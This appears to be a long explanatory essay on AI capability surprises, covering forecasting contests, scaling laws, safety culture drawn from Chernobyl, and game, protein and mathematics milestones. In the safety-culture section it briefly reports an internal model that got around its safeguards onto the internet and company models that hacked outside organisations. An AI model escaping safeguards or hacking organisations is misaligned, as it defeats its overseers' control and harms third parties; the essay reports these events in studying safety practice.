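# When AI learns faster than its makers expect: how researchers react and what it does to safety practice

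## What is a capability surprise, and what is safety culture?

AI developers plan their safety work around a guess about what the next system will be able to do. For language and mathematics, that guess has often been too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, opened a contest in which paid forecasters predicted future scores on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

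This was a capability surprise, meaning that an AI system gained an ability sooner, or to a higher level, than a recorded forecast said it would. The gap between the forecast and the later measurement must also be larger than the uncertainty the forecaster stated. A forecaster who writes "13%, though 50% wouldn't shock me" has not made much of a mistake if the score turns out to be 50%. The MATH forecasters, by contrast, thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *Language models surprised us* on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. The contest's website capped how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, but Eli Lifland, one of the participants, commented afterwards that the result would very likely have landed above his 95th percentile even without the cap.

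Forecasters can be wrong about how fast AI will reach a given level of ability, or about what level it will reach by a given date. Often the same error can be described either way. The surprise on the MATH benchmark was about the level reached by a fixed date. An example about speed comes from a 2016 survey, in which machine-learning experts expected AI to be able to write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, around 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence, systems could do it in 2021.

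Surprises about what kind of ability a model gains are harder to document, since nobody records a forecast for something that has not occurred to them. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) were surprised to find that general language models could work as simple recommendation systems with hardly any training data for that purpose. They describe no earlier forecast that this finding contradicted, so it doesn't meet the definition.

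Another kind of surprise is late discovery, where the model had the ability all along and nobody knew. The video game AI Dungeon ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the game's developers had adapted for fantasy role-play. Ganguli and colleagues recount that players could get it to discuss any topic they liked with the right inputs. GPT-3 had gained these abilities when OpenAI trained it, but people learned only later how many of them the game exposed. This is arguably the worst kind of surprise for safety, because the public may already be using the model when its developers find out.

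### Why developers have to test for abilities

A neural network uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The parameters start out roughly random, and so do the guesses. A program measures how far each guess was from the actual next word, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text in a long first stage called pre-training. They then usually train the model on narrower material to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

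Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the error to reduce, but they don't write rules for adding numbers or translating French. During training, the model may develop any ability that helps reduce that error, and the developers learn which ones it developed by testing it.

What they can predict quite well is the average error, which the field calls the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the model's size, its data and its training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training). In its simplest form it reads

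L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to training runs they have already done. If b were 0.05, to pick a number for illustration, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%. Ganguli and colleagues describe the fit as remarkably consistent over several orders of magnitude, and they argue that this takes much of the risk out of investing in large models.

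The average covers all the text in the test data, and any one task is a tiny part of it, so performance on a single task is harder to predict. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. On three-digit addition, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Extrapolating from the small models would have predicted a score near zero for the largest. Researchers call this an emergent ability, one that appears absent in smaller models and present in larger ones without a visible gradual rise.

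Researchers usually test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MATH, for example, asks for free-form answers to problems from high-school contests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects, on which pure guessing earns about 25%. Benchmarks let researchers compare models with each other, but comparisons with people are less reliable than they look. The often-quoted human range on MATH, 40% to 90% for computer science undergraduates, comes from a sample of 20 problems that the students had an hour to solve, calculating by hand. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's essay found these details in the original paper and suspected that the time limit explained much of the students' difficulty.

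A score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through prompting, tools or further training. One commenter on Steinhardt's results recalled that the only MATH scores available to the 2021 forecasters came from models that nobody had prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. A model may therefore score low because it lacks the ability or because nobody has found out how to bring it out. This ambiguity is most troubling with frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, because developers can't look to a stronger model already in use to learn what to expect.

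### Who was surprised?

The designers of a system, outside experts, forecasters and the public have different information, so a result that surprises one group may not surprise another, and it is rarely accurate to say that everyone was surprised. In a comment under Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), a participant in the forecasting contest wrote that he had recused himself from the MMLU question because he knew the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's next big model, many months before the public did.

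Expertise doesn't reliably help forecasters either. Steinhardt's own group had created MATH, and in 2021 he thought the hired forecasters were too optimistic in predicting a score of 52% for 2025. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He was outside the team that built the winning model, so we can't infer from his error what its developers expected. Newspapers called OpenAI's ChatGPT "breathtaking", but this was a reaction rather than evidence of a failed forecast, since hardly any of their readers had made a forecast about the chatbot.

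### Safety culture, from reactors to AI companies

How a surprise affects an organisation depends partly on the safety culture it already has. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in its report on the causes of the April 1986 Chernobyl accident. People began using the term before its meaning was settled, so INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". More simply, it is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets when it competes with other goals.

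IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), INSAG's second review of the accident, shows what the absence of such habits looked like. The operators could not bring the reactor to the 700 megawatts that their test procedure required. Instead of stopping to think, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at about 200 megawatts. In 1983, staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered a fault in the design of the control rods. Inserting them to shut the reactor down could at first boost the reaction. Nobody corrected the fault. INSAG therefore found safety culture deficient among Soviet designers and regulators as well as operators. In the foreword to IAEA's *INSAG 15*, the agency's then director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later called safety culture a vital element of safety discussions in many industries.

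Any organisation can claim to have a safety culture, which is an obvious weakness of the concept. INSAG predicted that everyone would answer "But this is what we do already". It proposed looking for tangible evidence, and its 1991 report ends with pages of questions that an assessor could ask at a nuclear plant. Several of them could be asked at an AI company with little change.

Staffing is one sign of safety culture. INSAG calls for enough experienced people to carry out safety duties without undue haste. In early December 2026, the UA.News article *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. This is a real sign, but the figures are the company's own and mean little unless we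 know how many employees did not move.

INSAG also asks what managers do when safety delays the start of a plant. The nearest AI equivalent is a delay to a training run. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A delay is better evidence than a statement of values because the company gives something up and outsiders can eventually check the date. Anthropic's delay is partial, since UA.News reports that its smaller-scale research continues. In September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, at what it called a competitive cost, but only after an internal model had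 got around its safeguards and onto the internet. Pausing after an accident is welcome, but it is weaker evidence of habit than pausing before one happens.

On incidents, INSAG's test is whether staff report errors even when no harm resulted. For an AI company, it is often revealing who found the problem first. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's disclosures, including two that contrast in this respect. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced that its models had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Incident counts alone would be misleading here, because a company that looks harder will find more.

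Authority to stop work is the hardest of these to see from outside. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting deployment among the components that company policies share. Someone must still be able to invoke those conditions against the chief executive's wishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind has that power. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends ending that right. The institute is hardly neutral, since it exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before most of the disclosures on KTVU's list. Still, who can stop work is a matter of fact, and a company could settle it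 by publishing the answer.

Public statements are much weaker evidence than any of this, whether they warn or reassure. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September that their own technology could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain. Reassurances deserve the same suspicion. The Future of Life Institute found that those from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct.

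### Hindsight and selection

INSAG's first report on Chernobyl relied on the accounts of Soviet experts, who blamed the operators almost entirely. Six years later, INSAG concluded that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. Explanations made after the outcome is known tend to need this kind of correction.

Much of the testimony about AI surprises relies on people's memories of what they expected. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told an interviewer that he used to think anything like a human mind was hundreds of years off. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's leading researchers, told a US Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Both are probably telling the truth, but people misremember their expectations, either exaggerating their old scepticism or deciding that they had seen it coming. Written forecasts would provide a reliable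 record, and Planned Obsolescence notes that machine-learning researchers rarely make any. Steinhardt believes the median researcher would have forecast progress on MATH less accurately than his forecasters did, but he admits that he has no advance predictions to check this against. One of his readers argued in 2022 that even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged, as few people do, that he was saying so in hindsight.

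The other trap is selective memory: people retell the cases where a system beat a cautious forecast, and usually forget the bold forecasts that failed. In the same contest that produced the MATH result, progress on recognising deliberately altered images was slower than predicted, and the experts surveyed in 2016 had expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred. People seldom mention these misses alongside the MATH result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* opens with a related complaint that every other AI paper seems to begin by declaring that progress has been fast, while few people say how fast or whether anyone predicted it.

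Some forecasters publish their failures. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions and finds that its misses were mostly about timing. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It graded this a miss a year later, but somebody has since spent that much. The most reliable evidence comes from people who score a whole batch of forecasts at once, so that nobody can pick out the striking ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews all ten qualitative predictions its author made in mid-January of that year. A numerical forecast from the same set, for the length of software task that AI would complete half the time, already looked too conservative by early March.

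## Which AI systems learned faster than their makers expected?

Few forecasts were written down, so fewer surprises are documented than AI folklore suggests. For several famous systems, the only advance forecast came from an outsider. For others, we have only what the builders said after they knew the result.

### Backgammon, Go and chess

Gerald Tesauro of IBM was one of the first AI designers to describe being surprised by their own system. In the early 1990s he built TD-Gammon, a small neural network that estimated each side's chance of winning from a given backgammon position. The network started with random parameters and played both sides of every game. After each move, the learning rule shifted the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, the rule shifted the last estimate towards the actual result.

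Tesauro wrote in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that learning backgammon through self-play, starting from random moves, had looked unlikely to work. Random players are very bad, and a game between two of them can last hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Yet the network learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After about 300,000, it played roughly as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert moves and had human backgammon knowledge built in. He then gave TD-Gammon some of that knowledge too, and after 1.5 million practice games it lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. The result was probably a surprise, but Tesauro published no figure in advance to measure it against, and an inventor has some motive to make success sound unlikely.

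Forecasts do exist for Go, though they came from outsiders. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired that computers might need ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, did it in less than two. It learned first from positions in human games and then by playing against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1.

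Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, and after losing the first game he told reporters that he was very surprised. His forecast was more reasonable than it now looks, because he had to judge AlphaGo by its games against Fan Hui, a much weaker professional, and DeepMind had spent the five months since then improving the program. DeepMind had far better information, because it could test every new version against the last, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) reports that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

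AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without any human games, more clearly surprised its designers. After 36 hours of training it overtook the program that had beaten Lee, and after three days it won a match against that program 100–0. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues used the word "surprisingly" about the 36 hours, since the older program had trained for months. They didn't say how long they had expected AlphaGo Zero to take.

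Later that year DeepMind applied the same method to chess. The new program, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The four-hour training time became famous, but DeepMind had used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games. The same training would have taken much longer on ordinary hardware.

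Tord Romstad, who co-created Stockfish, objected that DeepMind had given the programs exactly one minute per move, which made Stockfish's methods for deciding when to spend longer on a move useless. He also complained that Stockfish had too little memory for its number of processors and that the version was a year old. These were fair complaints, and DeepMind ran a longer match with three hours per side and more memory. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, according to the company's 2018 paper in Science. That settled most of the argument about which program was stronger. But nobody seems to have published a forecast of AlphaZero's training time, so although its four hours of training were strikingly fast, they don't count as a capability surprise.

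### Proteins and language

GPT-3 astonished the public with an ability its designers had deliberately pursued. A user could put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern for a fourth without any change to its parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI hypothesized that this ability would grow with size, and tested the hypothesis by training a model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2.

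On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64% without examples and 71% with them. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86%, compared with a previous best of 68%. OpenAI's researchers had expected the general result, though they could not have said in advance which individual skills would appear, as the sudden jump in three-digit addition shows. When users began posting impressive demonstrations that summer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the hype was "way too much".

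A few months later, DeepMind surprised biologists. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. In the CASP contest, held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable with laboratory results.

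DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the protein structure prediction contest in 2018. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist working on the same problem, wrote afterwards that if progress continued at that rate, the problem might be solved in two more contests, or about four years, at least for a protein's overall shape. AlphaFold 2 took only one more contest. In 2020 its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. AlQuraishi agreed with the organisers that the problem was solved for single protein chains, in an essay whose title compared the feeling to a child leaving home. His forecast was conditional and loosely worded, so being off by two years is not a serious error. DeepMind seems to have made no public forecast of its own score, and we can't tell how surprised its team was.

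Around the same time, OpenAI researchers accidentally found a network that learned much later than they thought it could. They were training small networks on arithmetic tables, such as division on a clock with 97 hours instead of 12. They showed the network half of the table and tested it on the other half. In one run, the network memorised the first half within about a thousand training steps but did badly on the second. Researchers would normally stop training at this point, because more training usually makes a network rely even more on memorising.

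According to MIT Technology Review, two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. When they looked again, the networks had worked out the rule and could fill in the missing answers. In the run on division, this took nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues named the effect "grokking" in a 2022 paper. Nobody had written down a forecast, but the accident is decent evidence that the researchers didn't expect this, because otherwise they would have run the experiments that long on purpose.

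Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. The staff had mostly misjudged how people would respond to it. They had less reason to be surprised by what ChatGPT could do, since OpenAI had been selling developers access to similar models for months.

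Outside experts underestimated how fast the technology would improve. In a survey a few months before ChatGPT's launch, machine-learning researchers expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Its author, who funded AI research, spoke to many researchers who had already seen ChatGPT and were still surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning.

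### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme 60 Minutes said that a Google model had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior Google executive, told the programme that with very little prompting in Bengali, the model could now translate all of the language. If this were true, it would be very surprising, because a model cannot work out the vocabulary of a language it has never seen.

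Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had led Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google's own paper on the model, PaLM, listed Bengali in the training data. Bengali made up only about 0.026% of the text, but PaLM had trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the data included roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali. A person reading 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need years to read that much.

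Google answered that nobody had specifically trained PaLM to translate. That is probably true, and the skill may well have surprised people at the company, but it is a smaller claim than saying PaLM learned a language from nothing. Language models ordinarily gain abilities without being specifically trained for them. One look at a published table was enough to find the mistake, so it makes sense to check the training data before accepting that a model learned something without being taught.

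### Mathematics in 2026

The mathematics results of 2026 are much harder to dismiss, because outsiders can check many of them by machine. Mathematicians write the argument in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the famous problem or merely resembles it, so people still have to do that.

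As late as August, the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, seemed beyond the reach of AI. Posed in 1859, it says that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Anthropic asked its model Claude to prove the hypothesis that month. Claude failed, but it produced a new partial result about related questions. Scientific American was impressed by that result but judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

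**Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI was first to claim one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that they do. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

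The company had started training the model behind the proof only on 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, plus a few problems it considered easier. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove a statement while others tried to disprove it.

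One of the "easier" problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. "Our agents surprised us," OpenAI wrote. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group ran around 10,000 agents at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean.

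This is the makers' own account of their surprise, but it is about the Euler problem. By the time OpenAI put most of its effort into Navier–Stokes, it considered that problem the most promising, so the second success can't have been quite as unexpected. Some outsiders found it hard to believe. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the underlying approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Scientific American that a proof would be "a big surprise for us".

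How much the model did alone is in dispute. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, relying heavily on AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its work only after hearing about their progress. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their drafts, which they had put into its coding tool, and says he got no answer.

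OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It admits that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It also points out that the two results about the Euler equations differ, because Buckmaster and Alpöge's fluid has an outside force acting on it and OpenAI's doesn't. I think that's a good argument against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out a useful hint, since just knowing that a problem can be solved helps people decide where to use 10,000 agents.

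In September, nobody had independently verified OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI had checked the proof itself using Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but that further scrutiny was still to come. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

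OpenAI's result also allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, which the official rules permit. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that the speed can become infinite with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* described the proof, so this claim remains open too.

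On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Checking so many will be slow, and in November Engadget still expected confirmation to take some time (*Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*). We don't yet know how many of the manuscripts are correct and new.

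One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that a strip of fixed width contains no zeros, rather than that the zeros lie on a line. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said he had never thought he would see even this proved in his lifetime. Researchers who examined the proof found many familiar ideas in it. Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them.

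Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The note was accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean code.

Alpöge himself chose the approach, which was to adapt Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had supplied and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

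The proof was checked quickly. On 21 November the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared full confidence in it in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the Riemann hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Several independent checkers then accepted that file, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

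Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, had an obvious interest in the result. He announced it the week the company's shares began trading, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*. But anyone with enough computing power can run the checks on the proof, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it. One team has cut the code to about 76,000 lines and called it correct, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

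The 21 November certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised version, which extends the hypothesis to a family of similar functions. Keating considers the generalised version vastly more important.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in December no journal had yet published a complete, human-readable account of the proof. Alpöge had said that a machine-written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure. The Clay Institute has not decided about the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

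Mathematicians were shocked. Keating called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than October's result. Many of his colleagues had assumed that a proof would need entirely new theories, and they don't yet know whether this one contains any. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians now know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". The mathematician Eugenia Cheng was less impressed. She compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a fine achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with mountaineering.

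Still, I can't find a dated forecast that this proof contradicts. Keating described his expectations afterwards. Alpöge wrote that what he saw "so amazed me", but he is a mathematician who used Claude, so his amazement isn't evidence of what the people who trained it expected. The best evidence from before the proof is from August, when Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to produce it and the attempt failed. Another version helped produce the proof about three months later.

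### When the designers were surprised too

Designers were rarely surprised by the ability they were trying to build. OpenAI expected GPT-3 to learn from examples, and DeepMind had far better evidence about AlphaGo than Lee Sedol did. In both cases, the people who were clearly surprised were outside the company. The same appears true of AlphaFold 2 and the Riemann proof, based on the available record, though their makers may have been surprised without saying so.

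The designers themselves were mostly surprised by work they considered a long shot or a sideline. Tesauro doubted that a network could learn from random play. Burda and Edwards had forgotten to stop an experiment, and OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem while the company was pursuing bigger goals. AlphaGo Zero is a partial exception, because DeepMind was trying to build a strong player and was surprised only by how quickly it succeeded.

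None of these people published a forecast with numbers beforehand. The only numerical forecast by a system's makers in any of these cases was OpenAI's bet on how many people would use ChatGPT. A company may also like to say its product surprised it, because this makes the product sound powerful, so such statements deserve some suspicion when no earlier prediction supports them.

For safety, the worry is unexpected progress in skills that a company isn't focusing on. A company usually tests for the skills it is trying to build. It has much less reason to test for those it thinks are unlikely to emerge, which could easily include a dangerous one.

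## How far off have forecasts of AI progress been?

People who build AI systems rarely publish forecasts, so the best measurements of forecasting error come from contests and surveys of other people. Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest produced the MATH forecast and also covered three other benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

Steinhardt commissioned the forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Besides MATH and the multiple-choice test MMLU, the forecasts covered Something Something v2, where a model has to recognise what is happening in a video, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the model. For each benchmark, the forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June 2022 and by the same date in each of the next three years.

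Each forecaster drew a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they thought each possible score was. Hypermind combined these curves into one group forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% range |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside the range, towards the top |
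| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside the range, towards the bottom |

Steinhardt found the last row somewhat worrying. Resistance to tampering is a safety property, and it was improving more slowly than expected while the models' abilities were improving faster.

The MATH result depended heavily on the question's closing date. Google's model Minerva set the record of 50.3% on the day the question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

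### How to score a forecast

The simplest way to judge a probabilistic forecast is to check which percentile of its distribution the actual result fell at. A result at the 99th percentile means the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to anything higher. Over many questions, a good forecaster's results should spread evenly across the percentiles rather than cluster near the 50th, with about one in ten falling outside the 90% range.

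In Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly only about 5% of the time. But one good language model can raise the record on both MATH and MMLU, so this is weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% suggests.

Platforms such as Hypermind pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they really believe. A common example is the logarithmic score

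S = ln p(x)

where x is the actual result and p(x) is the height of the forecaster's curve at that point. A higher score is better.

Suppose two forecasters both expect a model to score 40% on a test, and both express their uncertainty as a bell curve. The confident one uses a standard deviation of 3 points and the cautious one uses 15. If the model scores 40%, the confident forecaster gets a slightly better log score (−2.0) than the cautious one (−3.6). If the model scores 70%, both are wrong by 30 points, but the confident forecaster gets −52 and the cautious one gets −5.6.

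This is why giving the actual result almost no chance is worse than missing it by many points. Anyone planning around the cautious forecast would have made some preparation for a score of 70%, unlike anyone planning around the confident one. The MMLU forecast missed by only about 10 points, but it was bad because the group had nearly ruled out the result.

Steinhardt considered several possible reasons for his forecasters' errors. They earned only about $20 each per question. The website also limited the width of some probability curves, which may have made the forecasts worse. Lifland thought there was about a 40% chance that, without the limit, his own MMLU range would have included the actual result.

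Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a second group, Samotsvety, which had a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. He set no limit on how wide the forecast could be. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast. The team had therefore given only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher than that by 2026.

A sudden jump also had some precedent. One of Steinhardt's readers pointed to LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who had looked at a few such histories would probably have predicted a wider range of possible scores for MATH.

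### The 2023 round

In July 2022, after a one-hour exercise with his research group, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, according to Planned Obsolescence's review of expert surprise. He had slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated the MMLU score. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well.

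Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range, even though they had a month more information than Steinhardt. He had publicly warned that their central estimate, then 72.5%, looked too low because combining two existing systems would probably give 74.2%.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had correctly listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. But he forgot that new models would also train on more data, and that the next record-holder might have trained on less specialised mathematical text than the last. The winning system, based on GPT-4, had trained on 1.5 billion tokens of such text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. These errors partly cancelled out. He acknowledged that two good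 forecasts are a small sample.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the question's rules. A few weeks after the deadline, another team reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. Steinhardt's question didn't allow models to run code, because many contest problems become much easier with a calculator. A forecast of 84% would therefore have been wrong under the rules, even though it was close to what GPT-4 could soon do with code.

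The original contest also asked for 2025 forecasts, and the central estimate for MATH was 52%. By 2025, the leading systems scored above 97% on a selection of 500 MATH problems.

### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting on general questions, mostly outside AI. Others were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. Participants made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds.

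Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
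| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

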